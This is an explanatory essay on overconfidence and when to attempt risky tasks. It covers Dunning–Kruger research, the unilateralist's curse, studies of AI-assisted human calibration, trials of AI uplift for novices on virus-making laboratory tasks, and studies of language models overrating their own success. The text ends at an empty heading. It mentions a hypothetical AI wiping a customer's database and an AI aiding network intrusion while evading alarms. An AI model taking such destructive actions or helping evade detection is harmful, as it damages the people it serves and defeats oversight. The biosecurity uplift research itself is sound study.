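Dev was safe with the boiler because he knew how bad a mistake would be. Knowing his own skill would not protect him if he didn't know about gas leaks. Suppose he thinks the worst outcome is a wasted $25 part. He would then try the repair if he thought his chance of success was above 20%. Even if he knew that his true chance was 40%, he would go ahead, and he would lose $5,900 on average.

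The same lack of knowledge can therefore make a task look both easier and safer than it is. Dunning says architects calculate how much concrete a building needs and then use eight times as much to guard against unforeseen dangers. Amateurs rarely leave such a margin, perhaps because they have never heard of a case that needed it.

People also attempt too much when somebody else pays for their failures. Suppose Dev rents his flat and would have to pay only $50 of the $9,900 if the repair failed, while his landlord and neighbours would pay the rest. He would then need only a 33% chance of success to make trying worthwhile for himself, but the threshold for everyone affected is still 99%. A selfish tenant whose chance was between the two would try the repair even if he knew exactly how skilled he was.

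In medicine, the patient bears most of the physical risk. Dunning reports that 80% of the first-year Australian doctors whose practical skills fell short of their confidence thought they knew how to put a catheter into a man's bladder well enough to teach it. Their tutors thought that none did, and that half still needed supervision. Unlike the selfish tenant, most doctors care about the patients they might harm, but they still do not feel the injury themselves.

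### Bold competitors

If overconfidence is so costly, it may seem strange that people are often overconfident. Johnson and Fowler (2009), in *The Evolution of Overconfidence*, offer an explanation based on competition. In their model, two competitors each decide whether to claim a prize worth *r*, such as food. If only one claims it, she gets it for free. If both do, they fight, each pays a cost *c*, and the stronger one takes the prize. A competitor's average payoff is

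(chance of winning a fight) × (*r* − *c*) − (chance of losing a fight) × *c* + (chance of being the only claimant) × *r*

Each competitor claims the prize if she thinks she is stronger, but she misjudges her rival's strength by a random amount. Overconfident competitors also overrate their own strength.

Suppose a competitor thinks that she and her rival are equally strong. If the rival claims the prize half the time, and she would win half of their fights, then claiming it is worth ¾*r* − ½*c* to her on average, where *r* is the value of the prize and *c* is the harm she suffers in a fight. Not claiming is worth nothing, so she should claim whenever *r* is more than two thirds of *c*. But she only claims when she thinks she is stronger, so she needs a little overconfidence to make the better choice.

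Johnson and Fowler simulated populations in which successful strategies spread. When errors in judging rivals followed a bell curve, overconfidence took over if *r* was more than about 0.7 times *c*, and underconfidence took over below that. Unbiased competitors won only exactly at the threshold. In a simpler version, where every error was the same size, overconfidence was certain to take over only if *r* was more than 1.5 times *c*. The best amount of overconfidence or underconfidence grew with uncertainty about rivals.

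Overconfidence helps in this model partly because stronger rivals sometimes don't claim the prize. Dev doesn't have this advantage, because his boiler is equally hard to repair no matter who else is interested in it. The model also measures how well competitors do against each other rather than as a group. When both claim the prize, they lose a combined 2*c* fighting over something that one of them could have had without a fight.

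The competitors also compare only their strengths and never weigh the prize against the harm from a fight. Overconfidence therefore has the same effect as a lower attempt threshold. Someone who knew her true chances and calculated the threshold correctly would not need the false belief. Johnson and Fowler accept that overconfidence is a short-cut to the same choices. Marshall, Trimmer and colleagues, in *On evolutionary explanations of cognitive biases*, make a related distinction between biased beliefs, which can be optimal, and biased outcomes, which are not.

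Whether people evolved to be overconfident depends on how valuable prizes were and how harmful fights were in the distant past, and nobody has measured either. *Overconfidence is universal?* points out that the same model produces underconfidence when the prize is small relative to the harm from fighting. Johnson and Fowler themselves suggest that overconfidence may now do harm where fights have become more destructive, as in war. They also expect people to be most overconfident in unfamiliar situations, which are often the most dangerous.

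### Learning by trying

A failed attempt can still teach something. If the lesson is worth *S* whether or not the attempt succeeds, the threshold falls to

(*L* − *S*) / (*G* + *L*)

If Dev would value the practice at $30, the threshold for the washing machine drops from 50% to 35%. His true chance of 40% is now high enough, and the attempt is worth $10 on average. He is right to try, although he does so because he overestimates his chance of success. The threshold for the boiler falls only from 99% to 98.7%, so if he wants to learn about boilers, he should practise on one that isn't connected to the gas.

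Confidence may also improve the chance of success by helping people keep going. Dunning suggests that it is useful when people carry out a plan but dangerous when they make one. A general may want to make the troops confident on the day of a battle. But in the weeks before, an overconfident general may decide that the army does not need more reserves or protective gear.

This advice is sensible, but Dunning offers it as a suggestion, not a finding. Planning and doing are also hard to separate. For example, confidence may help a climber carry out her plan on the last slope before a summit, but she also has to judge whether the weather is getting bad enough to turn back.

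### The cost of holding back

Another neighbour, Hana, has a 90% chance of repairing her washing machine but thinks it is only 40%. She faces the same stakes as Dev, so she doesn't try, and misses an average gain of $80. Dev lost only $20 by trying. The cost of a wrong choice in either direction is

(*G* + *L*) × (distance between the true chance and the threshold)

Hana's true chance is 40 percentage points from the threshold and Dev's is only 10, so her mistake costs four times as much.

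Hana's mistake may also last longer. If Dev floods his kitchen, he will have some reason to doubt his skill. Hana pays for a repair and never finds out that she could have done it herself. She also misses the practice, so if she keeps avoiding repairs, she may eventually become as bad at them as she thinks she is.

Dunning describes an experiment in which low confidence seems to have held capable people back. He and Ehrlinger gave students a science test on which men and women did equally well. The women's estimates of how many questions they had got right were 13% lower than the men's, and they ranked themselves 17 percentile points lower. When the researchers asked who might like to enter a science quiz later in the session, 70% of the men were interested but only 49% of the women. The difference was linked to how well the students thought they had done, not to their actual scores.

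These results do not show whether the women were too cautious or the men too bold, because the two groups were compared only with each other. Dunning speculates that similar beliefs affect people's careers, but entering a quiz is a much smaller decision. Still, if people decide whether to enter a contest by how confident they feel, some who would have done well will stay out.

### Who takes advice to doubt themselves?

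One objection to countering overconfidence by telling everyone to doubt themselves more is that only competent people will listen. The top quarter on Kruger and Dunning's tests already ranked themselves too low, so more doubt would make them less accurate.

The mountain rescue example suggests that the objection fails if everyone follows the advice equally. When all 1,000 people lowered their self-estimates by 0.5, the team lost about half of its unsuitable volunteers but only about a quarter of its able ones. The able ones tended to have higher self-estimates, so fewer of them were close to the cutoff for volunteering.

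If only the able people followed the advice, the team would get 32 able volunteers instead of 44 and still have 100 unsuitable ones, which is worse than giving no advice. If the unsuitable people lowered their self-estimates by half as much as the able people, about 70 of them would still volunteer. The proportion of able volunteers would be almost the same as before, but the team would have about 30 fewer unsuitable volunteers and 12 fewer able ones. This would be an improvement only if each unsuitable rescuer did at least 40% as much harm as an able one did good.

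There is some evidence that less skilled people respond less to feedback. In a study by Sheldon and colleagues that Dunning cites, business students learned their scores on a test of emotional intelligence and could then buy a book on the subject at half price. Of the top quarter, 64% wanted the book, compared with 19% of the bottom quarter. In another study, strong students got better at predicting their exam results as a psychology course went on, while weak students stayed too optimistic.

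Neither study tested general advice to be humble. The low scorers may have thought the book, or emotional intelligence itself, was useless. The Boggle players lowered their opinion of themselves once they learned how many words they had missed. The objection is plausible but unproven, and it is strongest when the advice is vague. A warning that gas leaks can kill gives Dev a reason to leave the boiler alone without discouraging Hana from working on her washing machine.

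### The most optimistic person decides

A group can take too many risks even if none of its members is overconfident. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes groups in which any member can act alone in a way that affects everyone. The members all want what is best for everyone, but they judge it independently and sometimes wrongly. If each acts on her own judgement, the most optimistic member decides for the whole group, which Bostrom and colleagues call the unilateralist's curse.

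Suppose ten biologists each know how to make a dangerous virus and are deciding whether to publish the method. Publishing would do more harm than good, and each biologist has a 90% chance of realising this. The chance that all ten keep quiet is

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%

So there is a 65% chance that at least one of them publishes, even though each is usually right. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* uses the same figures for ten groups that campaign about the treatment of AI systems.

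Bostrom and colleagues let people estimate how good or bad the action would be, with errors that follow a bell curve. If the action is harmful by one standard deviation of these errors, the chance that somebody does it rises quickly with the number of people who can:

| People who can act | Chance that someone does |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 10 | 82% |
| 20 | 97% |

The curse also means that people with poor judgement are more likely to be the ones who act. Suppose an action is harmful, and most people would go ahead only if they overestimated its value by at least two standard deviations of their usual error. Someone whose errors are twice as large would need to be off by only one of her own standard deviations, so she has a 16% chance of wrongly going ahead, compared with about 2% for each of the others. She may also be worse at carrying out the action, according to the article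 on digital minds.

Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, a landowner who released European rabbits in Australia in 1859. He reportedly said that a few rabbits "could do little harm", but they multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. Many other people could have released rabbits, and we do not know how many considered it and decided against it. Austin may have been the most optimistic of them, or just the first to think of it. Gregory Lewis (2018), in *Horsepox synthesis*, raises the same question about the scientists who made horsepox, a relative of smallpox, in a laboratory.

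Experiments give better evidence that people are subject to the curse. *It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) reports eight experiments with 1,518 people, including elected policymakers, doctors, judges and AI researchers. People often went ahead when the action looked only slightly better than the alternative, even though others might have known more. But they also disliked being the only one to blame if things went badly, which made them more careful when few people could act and they knew the stakes were high.

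### Lifting the curse, and what it costs

Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position become less willing to act alone, and suggest several ways. The simplest is to talk and share information. This may resolve the disagreement, but it takes time, and sometimes sharing the information is itself the danger, as it is for the biologists.

Someone who cannot talk to the others can still consider that if she were the only one to go ahead, everyone else would have decided against it, which would be evidence that she is too optimistic. She should therefore act only if the benefit looks large, just as a sensible bidder at an auction offers less than she thinks an item is worth. Bostrom and colleagues calculated this threshold for a case in which the true values of possible actions vary as much as people's errors do. With two people, each should act only if her estimate is more than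 0.54 standard deviations above zero, and with four people, more than 1.

The group can also agree on who decides. In 1974, American microbiologists paused research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they had discussed its safety. They agreed on guidelines at the Asilomar conference the following year. A vote also works well. If the ten biologists published only when at least six were in favour, the chance of a wrong decision to publish would fall from 65% to about one in 7,000. This assumes they make mistakes independently. The risk would be much higher if they had all read the same misleading paper.

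Requiring everyone to agree would create the opposite problem, because the most pessimistic person would decide. If publishing were a good idea and any of the ten people could block it, there would be a 65% chance that at least one of them would.

Going along with the group can also suppress good ideas. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the Vietnam War. Most people with access to the papers presumably thought he should not leak them, so following an imaginary vote among them would have stopped him. Bostrom and colleagues admit that their principle might have done more harm than good in the past, although people may remember the mavericks who were right better than those who were wrong.

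*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a LessWrong post, argues that people who defy their group already face plenty of pressure not to, from loyalty to their friends to the threat of lawsuits and prison. A commenter replies that the curse applies only to people who share the same goals. Many of the officials who kept the Pentagon Papers secret had taken part in what the papers revealed, so their silence was poor evidence that a leak would harm the public. Another commenter suggests that people should think for themselves but act together, which is close to what Bostrom and colleagues advise.

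Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, argues that the harm from boldness depends on what happens after the first step. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug should usually pass it on for testing despite signs of side effects, because later trials will probably catch any danger. Similarly, most new businesses may be bad bets for their founders, but society gains from the few that succeed. In the attempt threshold, later checks reduce *L*, and benefits to other people increase *G*.

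Armstrong thinks the curse matters most where such checks are missing, as with rare disasters, poorly regulated industries and new technologies. He gives future AI as an example of all three. Governments in the 1920s were not equipped to control pollution, so nobody was likely to stop leaded petrol once it was on sale. Its designer therefore needed to be much more careful than the malaria researcher.

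## What changes when AI does part or all of the work?

AI can help people get better results on tasks they would do badly alone, but in the most direct experiment so far, it made them neither better nor worse at judging those results. If AI also encourages more people to try dangerous work, both successes and accidents can increase. AI systems working alone also tend to overestimate their chances of success.

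### Working without getting stuck

People who work alone get rough signs of how the work is going, because they slow down, get stuck or have to guess when it is going badly. If Ruth is writing a letter and hesitates between "affect" and "effect", she knows she may be about to make a mistake. If she asks a chatbot to write the letter, she never hesitates, and the chatbot produces the text just as smoothly whether it is right or wrong.

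The chatbot will probably give Ruth the right word for her letter. But she can no longer use her own effort to judge it, and she will be no better at choosing the word herself next time. Maya may not end up with a better letter, because if the chatbot writes "to Anna and me", she will think it is a mistake and change it back.

AI can also add misleading signs that an answer is right. In one study reviewed in *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026), Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made people more confident in an AI system's answers, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. In another, Li and colleagues found that people's confidence in their own judgements followed the confidence that an AI system expressed. Those who had worked with a confident system stayed more confident after they stopped using it.

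People may also learn less. Koch describes a study by Bastani and colleagues in which 994 students practised mathematics. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better during practice, but 17% worse than the comparison group when they later worked without it. A version that acted more like a tutor avoided much of this harm.

In *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues ran a randomised trial in which 573 consultants attempted data-science tasks outside their skills. Consultants with ChatGPT did better than those without it, though not as well as data scientists. Afterwards, there was no sign that using ChatGPT had made them better at answering technical questions on their own. For an employer, a good report is therefore weaker evidence than before of what its author could do alone.

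### Twenty logic problems with ChatGPT

In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction* (2025), Fernandes, Villa and colleagues tested whether people know how well they have done on a task when they use AI. Participants answered the twenty law-school logic questions from Jansen's study. They saw each question beside a ChatGPT window running GPT-4o and had to send it at least one message before answering.

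In the second of two experiments, 245 people used ChatGPT and 207 worked alone. The researchers promised everyone a small bonus for estimating their score accurately.

| | Actual score | Estimated score | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With ChatGPT | 13.3 | 17.1 | 3.8 |
| Alone | 9.7 | 13.6 | 3.9 |

People with ChatGPT scored 3.6 questions higher than people without it, and estimated their scores 3.5 questions higher. They allowed almost exactly for ChatGPT's help, so they overestimated themselves about as much as people without it. The title of Aalto University's press release, *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, is therefore misleading. The first experiment seemed to show that ChatGPT users overestimated themselves more, but it had no comparison group of its own and relied on Jansen's older data.

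The second experiment has a weakness too. The researchers excluded 43 of the 250 people who worked alone but only five of the 250 who used ChatGPT, mostly for finishing too quickly. A careless person with ChatGPT has to wait for its replies, so more careless people may have stayed in that group.

ChatGPT did not affect metacognitive sensitivity either, which is how well people's confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones. When one right answer and one wrong answer from the same person were compared, the person was more confident in the right one 62% of the time on average with ChatGPT and 61% without, where chance would give 50%. Losing the signs of effort did not measurably reduce this sensitivity, perhaps because those signs had not helped people much.

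### Overrating the tool

In the first experiment, 246 people using ChatGPT scored 13.0 on average but thought they had scored 16.5. They thought ChatGPT would have scored 17.7 on its own, but it averaged 13.7 over 100 attempts. Much of their error was therefore about how well ChatGPT performs.

The people who used ChatGPT thought they would have scored 11.6 without AI, which was also too high, since people in Jansen's study averaged 9.5. But they had given the same figure before they started, so an hour or less with ChatGPT had not made them think they were better at logic.

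Many participants seem to have passed on whatever ChatGPT gave them. About three quarters of the messages to ChatGPT mostly copied the question, and 59% of participants described relying on it heavily. Nobody scored above 16, which suggests that ChatGPT kept failing the same few questions and that hardly anyone corrected its answers.

Like Goldman's novice, who has to decide how far to trust an expert, these participants had to decide how far to trust ChatGPT. Knowing their own skill at logic would have helped them only a little, because they also needed to know how often ChatGPT was wrong, and on which questions.

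### Did the Dunning–Kruger pattern disappear?

The Dunning–Kruger pattern persisted when people used AI, although Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, told Aalto University that the effect "vanishes". In the first experiment, the lowest-scoring group overestimated their scores by 4.5 questions and the highest-scoring group by 1.7. The lowest-scoring group again made the larger error in the second experiment, although the gap between the groups was smaller with ChatGPT than without it.

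The claim that the effect vanished comes from a statistical model. It uses the same *z* as the formula for d′:

*z*(estimated share right) = (*z*(actual share right) + *b*) / *σ*

Here *b* is general optimism, and *σ* is how loosely people's estimates follow their performance. If *σ* is 1, estimates rise in step with performance on this scale, and if it is larger, they rise more slowly. Fernandes and colleagues count the effect as present only if *σ* is above 1. In the second experiment, *σ* was about 1.53 for people working alone and 1.13 for people with ChatGPT, which was too close to 1 to distinguish from it.

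We can use the published values to calculate how much the model expects people to overestimate themselves, in percentage points:

| Actual share right | With ChatGPT | Alone |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | +24 | +26 |
| 50% | +21 | +19 |
| 80% | +10 | +5 |

The pattern is flatter with ChatGPT, but weak performers still overestimate themselves more than twice as much as strong ones. Even if *σ* were exactly 1, weak performers would overestimate themselves more than strong ones, because someone who gets 80% right has less room to guess too high.

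The model gives everyone in a group the same *σ*, so a large *σ* would not show that low scorers have less insight than high scorers. It would be another example of the loose link between estimates and performance that the noise-plus-bias account assumes.

We also cannot tell whether the people who scored low with ChatGPT were bad at logic, because the researchers did not test the same people without it. ChatGPT brought most people's scores close together, and someone could score low by overruling its right answers.

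### People who say they understand AI

Participants who used ChatGPT also filled in a questionnaire about how well they understood AI. Those who claimed more technical understanding overestimated their task scores more, with a correlation of 0.21 in the first experiment and 0.20 in the second. Aalto University calls this a reversal of the Dunning–Kruger effect.

These correlations explain only about 4% of the differences between people. Participants also rated their own understanding, so people who generally think highly of themselves would tend to score high on both measures. The researchers did not teach anyone about AI, so the result does not show that learning about AI makes people overconfident.

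Koch offers a broader theory, which he calls "metacognitive decoupling". He suggests that AI separates four things that used to go together: the quality of a person's work, their understanding, their calibration and their opinion of their own ability. People then judge their ability by the quality of the work, even if AI did most of it.

This proposal is based on other people's studies, each of which measured only some of the four. The logic experiments partly fit it. People's estimates rose with the quality of their answers, but their opinion of what they could do alone did not change, perhaps because a single session is too short.

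### Novices in a laboratory

Governments and AI companies worry that AI could help untrained people do biological work that might start an epidemic, whereas a wrong answer on a logic test harms nobody.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. (This is not the Hong of the symptom-sheet study.) Participants spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that together model how to make a virus from its genetic sequence. Half, chosen at random, could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025. Active Site, which ran the trial, describes it as the largest and longest of its kind in its summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

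Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). So few people succeeded that the results are consistent with AI more than doubling the success rate or cutting it by three quarters.

The AI group did better on some parts of the work. On one core task, 69% of them succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group. They were also more likely to start tasks, and at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked, more of them reached that stage. A later analysis that combined the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 times.

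The trial's closest measure of confidence was participants' ratings of their effort, frustration and performance, which were similar in both groups. Between the second and eighth weeks, however, people with AI came to think it less helpful, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. The people with AI had weeks of failed attempts to learn from, unlike the people who spent less than an hour on logic questions.

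Specialists and experienced forecasters had overestimated the novices, predicting that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. A member of the team, writing for METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, says the result led several people to lower their estimates of the risk. But the researcher warns that such trials may underestimate how much AI can help people who have had longer to learn how to use it.

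### Bad plans or clumsy hands?

People can fail in a laboratory because they lack practical skill or because their plan is bad. The low success rates seemed to show that a lack of practical skill was the main obstacle.

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (2026), Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and a colleague went back to the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the AI models. They looked at one task that began with a planning step people could complete on a computer. Of the 60 people in the AI group who got as far as requesting materials, 31 made their last attempt with a plan that could not have worked. Of the 29 with a workable plan, 12 succeeded.

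The success rate was therefore 41% among people with a workable plan and 20% overall. Some of this difference may be because the people who got the plan right were more able in general. But the AI models often gave wrong advice, and these novices often failed to notice. An expert would have been more likely to reject the advice, just as someone who knew about cameras would have questioned Wheeler's photograph.

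This obstacle may be shrinking. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants. A repeat of the trial could find that AI helps much more, because a novice's inability to check advice matters less when the advice is right.

### Biology questions on a computer

AI has already helped novices do clearly better on biology tasks that need no laboratory. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices hard biology problems to solve on a computer, in some cases with up to 13 hours. About 5% of answers were right without AI and 17% with it. The paper describes novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds, and their accuracy was a little more than three times as high.

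The evidence comes from small groups. Ten people without a scientific background alternated between working with and without AI, and 47 people with technical backgrounds mostly did one task each.

People with AI and people without it were both very overconfident. When they said they were 100% sure, those without AI scored about 35% and those with AI scored about 45%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that AI improved calibration.

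But people with AI also reported higher confidence throughout, so they may have been more overconfident on average. For example, people without AI might usually say they are 40% sure and be right 10% of the time, a gap of 30 percentage points, while people with AI might usually say they are 80% sure and be right 35% of the time, a gap of 45 points. The people with AI could still be better calibrated at every level of confidence, if people without AI were right only 25% of the time when they said they were 80% sure.

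The AI models often did better alone than with a novice. On one test of laboratory knowledge, the models scored about 61% on their own, while novices using them scored 42%. More than four in five novices tried to check the AI's answers, so too much trust was not the only problem. A person who cannot tell good advice from bad will accept some wrong answers and reject some right ones, and those rejections do more harm as the AI improves.

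### More successes and more failures

AI could reduce accidents by helping people succeed at tasks they would otherwise fail, or cause accidents by leading more people to attempt such tasks. We can work out which effect is larger if we know how much AI helps and how many more people try.

Suppose that 100 people attempt a task without AI and 5% succeed, so 95 fail. AI raises the success rate to 17%, as it did on the computer tasks. If the same 100 people try, 83 fail. The total number of failures falls only if

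(attempts with AI) / (attempts without AI) < (failure rate without AI) / (failure rate with AI)

The right-hand side is 0.95 / 0.83, or about 1.14. If AI encourages 15 more people to try, there will be slightly more failures than before, and successes will rise from five to about 20. If it encourages 100 more instead of 15, there will be 34 successes and 166 failures.

If AI raises the success rate on a task from 80% to 95%, people would have to attempt the task more than four times as often for the number of failures to rise. So even AI that improves people's success rate can cause more accidents, most likely on tasks that novices nearly always fail.

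AI can also make individual attempts more dangerous. Without help, Dev might give up on his boiler because he cannot get the cover off. With a chatbot's instructions, he might get as far as the gas pipe before making a mistake. Even if the chatbot raised his chance of success from 40% to 70%, he would still be far below the attempt threshold of 99%. In the laboratory trial, people with AI similarly got further but did not finish the core tasks more often. The trial did not measure accidents, however.

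If someone wants to cause an epidemic, the danger is that they will succeed. Overconfidence could even protect the public by leading them to waste months on a plan that could not work. More accurate advice from an AI would remove that protection.

None of these studies shows how many more people attempt a task because they have AI. The laboratory participants received hourly pay to attend, and the researchers assigned their tasks. To find out, researchers would have to offer people a choice of tasks, give only some people AI, and record both what they attempted and how well they did.

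### Do AI systems overrate themselves?

When an AI system does a whole task by itself, its estimate of its chance of success can determine whether anyone attempts it. Researchers usually measure this estimate by asking a language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, how confident it is.

*Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) reports a test in which six models answered multiple-choice questions about 37 programming languages. Weaker models' estimates of their own performance were much too high, while stronger models' estimates were more accurate. Models were also more overconfident about rare languages such as COBOL than about common ones such as Python.

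The statistical objections to the human studies mostly apply here too. The study uses accuracy both to rank the models and to calculate their errors, so a model with 80% stated confidence in every answer would produce the pattern no matter how well it could detect its own mistakes. Luck and regression to the mean are smaller problems, because most of the languages had about 1,000 questions.

The study's second measure of confidence has a worse problem, because it cannot show how confident a model is overall. The researchers repeatedly asked each model which of two questions it was more confident about, then converted its choices into scores between 0 and 1. These choices only rank the questions, since even a model that is sure of every answer has to choose one question from each pair. If the scores average about 0.5 for every model, one that gets 90% right will look underconfident and one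 that gets 30% right will look overconfident.

The published correlations do not help. The main one, 0.775, relates accuracy to the difference between the two measures of confidence, which is not the same as overestimation. The paper also reports identical results for the 37 languages and the six models, including a probability of about one in 50 million that chance alone would produce them. With only six models, even a perfect rank correlation would have a one in 360 probability of arising by chance, so the figures for the models must be a mistake.

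The paper leaves open whether the pattern has a purely statistical cause. Whatever the cause, a model that gives confident but usually wrong answers about COBOL can mislead a programmer who relies on it.

### Models that choose their own jobs

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) studied models' insight and choices as well as their overconfidence. They first asked each model to predict whether it could solve each of 1,140 programming tasks, and separately had it try them. Every model was overconfident, but most were better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they would fail.

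According to the dual-burden account, skill brings insight, so more capable models should be better at telling these tasks apart. Anthropic's more capable Claude models were better at it, but OpenAI's GPT models and Meta's Llama models showed no such trend. Greater skill therefore does not seem to be enough to bring insight.

Next, the researchers offered each model a series of nine contracts. A contract paid $1 if the model solved a programming task and cost it $1 if it failed, so accepting was worthwhile only if its chance of success was above 50%. The researchers chose the tasks so that each model could solve half of them. A model that accepted every contract would break even on average, and one that predicted its results perfectly, and so accepted only the tasks it could solve, would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered.

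The models' choices were roughly rational given their estimated chances of success, but those estimates were too high, so the models accepted too many contracts. Dev made much the same mistake with the washing machine. The test of rationality was fairly lenient, because the researchers worked out each model's attitude to risk from the same choices they were testing.

Some models learned from failure. Claude Sonnet 3.5 became much more selective, accepting about half of the contracts by the fifth one. It got no better at predicting which tasks it could do, but its profits rose because it turned down those it was least confident about. A model that accepts half of its contracts and succeeds on 65% of those earns 15 cents per contract offered. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour after failing and still made almost nothing.

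The models received the results of their earlier contracts, but every one still predicted that it would succeed more than half the time. The researchers switched off the models' hidden reasoning in this experiment because a model could otherwise have solved the task before deciding whether to accept it.

In a third experiment, models worked through 499 longer programming tasks and estimated their chance of success again after every step. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, partly because their confidence slowly rose on tasks they eventually failed. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the experiment, became much less overconfident. Models that could reason at length before answering did no better than the others.

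The newest models in these experiments, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from 2025. More capable models have replaced them, but we cannot assume that the newer ones judge themselves better, because self-knowledge did not reliably improve with capability. Barkan and colleagues warn that models' self-knowledge could improve quickly.

Better predictions of their own failures would make AI systems more useful and, in some hands, more dangerous. A system that made such predictions would be less likely to attempt a repair that wiped a customer's database. But if a criminal used it to break into a computer network, it would also be better at avoiding failed attempts, any one of which could raise the alarm.

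## What makes people notice their limits, or stops them when they do not?

People are most likely to notice their limits when they learn more of the skill or get clear results, but everyday experience often provides neither. Training people to state how confident they are can make them a little less overconfident, but it does little to show them which of their answers are wrong. Where failure would be serious, exams, supervision and fixed rules can stop people who never notice their limits from attempting tasks beyond them.

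### Why experience often fails to teach

Most adults rarely take tests that would expose the gaps in their knowledge, as Dunning points out. If Maya writes "to Anna and I" in an email, her colleagues understand her and are too polite to correct her. Other mistakes stay hidden, such as a loose electrical connection that is behind a wall and has not yet caused a fire.

When somebody does check, they can find that people are much less skilled than they think. In the study of newly graduated Australian doctors, all of the doctors thought they could take blood from a vein well enough to teach it. Their tutors thought only about 10% could, and that nearly half still needed supervision.

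Even an obvious failure may teach people little, because things go wrong for many reasons. Suppose skilled builders finish 60% of their jobs on time and unskilled builders finish 40%, since bad weather and late deliveries affect everyone. Priya is 80% sure that she is skilled, and then finishes a job late. If she weighs this evidence correctly,

chance that she is skilled = (0.8 × 0.4) / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6) ≈ 73%

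After three late jobs in a row, she should still think there is a 54% chance that she is skilled. She would learn faster from an exam that 90% of skilled builders pass but only 20% of unskilled ones do. Failing it once should lower her estimate from the initial 80% to 33%.

Regular scores do not always help either. Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, studied 2,860 volunteers who forecast world events over three years. They could see their scores throughout, but those with three years of experience were no better calibrated than those with one. (They were already fairly well calibrated, so they had little room to improve.)

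People can also learn their limits by watching someone more skilled, but only if they can see what that person does differently. The weakest students on Kruger and Dunning's grammar test learned almost nothing about their own rank from grading their classmates' work.

### People who reject the result

Some people get clear feedback and dismiss it. In a 2014 study by Sheldon, Dunning and Ames, only 19% of the lowest-scoring quarter of business students wanted a half-price book on emotional intelligence, compared with 64% of the highest-scoring quarter. Low scorers also tended to question the test's accuracy or relevance.

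The percentages show that optional training at work may not reach the people who need it most. They do not on their own show that the feedback discouraged anyone, because high scorers may have been more interested in the subject to begin with.

Dunning describes an even stronger reaction in a study by Prasad and colleagues, who confronted 49 people with evidence against their belief that Saddam Hussein was involved in the September 11 attacks. One changed his mind, seven denied ever having held the belief, and the other 41 kept it. Political loyalty probably made these people unusually stubborn. The Boggle players were much more willing to think less of themselves, perhaps because their self-respect didn't depend on the game.

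Vanity does not fully explain why people fail to notice their limits. In research by Ames and Kammrath on how well people read others' thoughts and feelings, narcissists rated their own ability higher than other people rated theirs, but narcissists' ratings followed their actual performance just as closely.

### Teaching the skill

If people cannot see their mistakes because they lack knowledge, teaching them should help. Ten minutes of training was enough to help people see their mistakes on Kruger and Dunning's card puzzles, but those puzzles depend on a single rule, and most skills require learning more than that.

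What people are taught can also affect their overconfidence. *The effects of procedural and conceptual knowledge on visual learning* compared people who learned only a procedure with people who also learned the concepts behind it. In all four tests, those who learned only the procedure were overconfident about the tasks they had practised. Those who also learned the concepts were overconfident at first, but showed no significant overconfidence by the end of the training or at a later test.

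The benefit did not last on new tasks. Neither group was significantly overconfident about them right after the training, but both were overconfident again at the later test. People may therefore learn the limits of their skill on familiar problems and still misjudge their skill on others.

Maya may be harder to teach than Ruth, because she has to give up her rule about "and I" before she can use the right one. Dunning cites a study in which London taxi drivers had to learn the streets of an imaginary new district in the middle of London. They did worse than people without their knowledge of the city, because that knowledge interfered. But the drivers' knowledge was correct, and Dunning only suggests that false beliefs might interfere in the same way.

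### Feedback after every case

Doctors could learn from their mistakes if they found out the correct diagnosis after each patient. Kuhn, van den Berg and colleagues (2021), in *Improving medical residents’ self-assessment of their diagnostic accuracy*, tested this with 69 trainee general practitioners in Rotterdam. Each trainee diagnosed twelve difficult written cases and rated their confidence from 1 to 9. About half, chosen at random, saw the correct diagnosis after each case.

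| | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 6.5 | 5.3 | 1.2 |
| Feedback | 5.9 | 5.1 | 0.8 |

Feedback did not significantly improve calibration. The trainees who received it were less confident, but mainly about diagnoses they had got right. Kuhn and colleagues suggest that seeing their own mistakes made the trainees more cautious about everything. The researchers made this comparison after seeing the main results, so it is less reliable than a planned one.

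An earlier study by Nederhand and colleagues found that the same kind of feedback did improve calibration, but most of its cases were easy. Someone who keeps getting easy cases right can improve her calibration by giving a high rating every time, without judging each case. On difficult cases she needs to know why she was wrong, and she cannot learn that from the correct diagnosis alone. Kuhn and colleagues therefore suggest also giving trainees feedback on their reasoning.

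### Scored predictions

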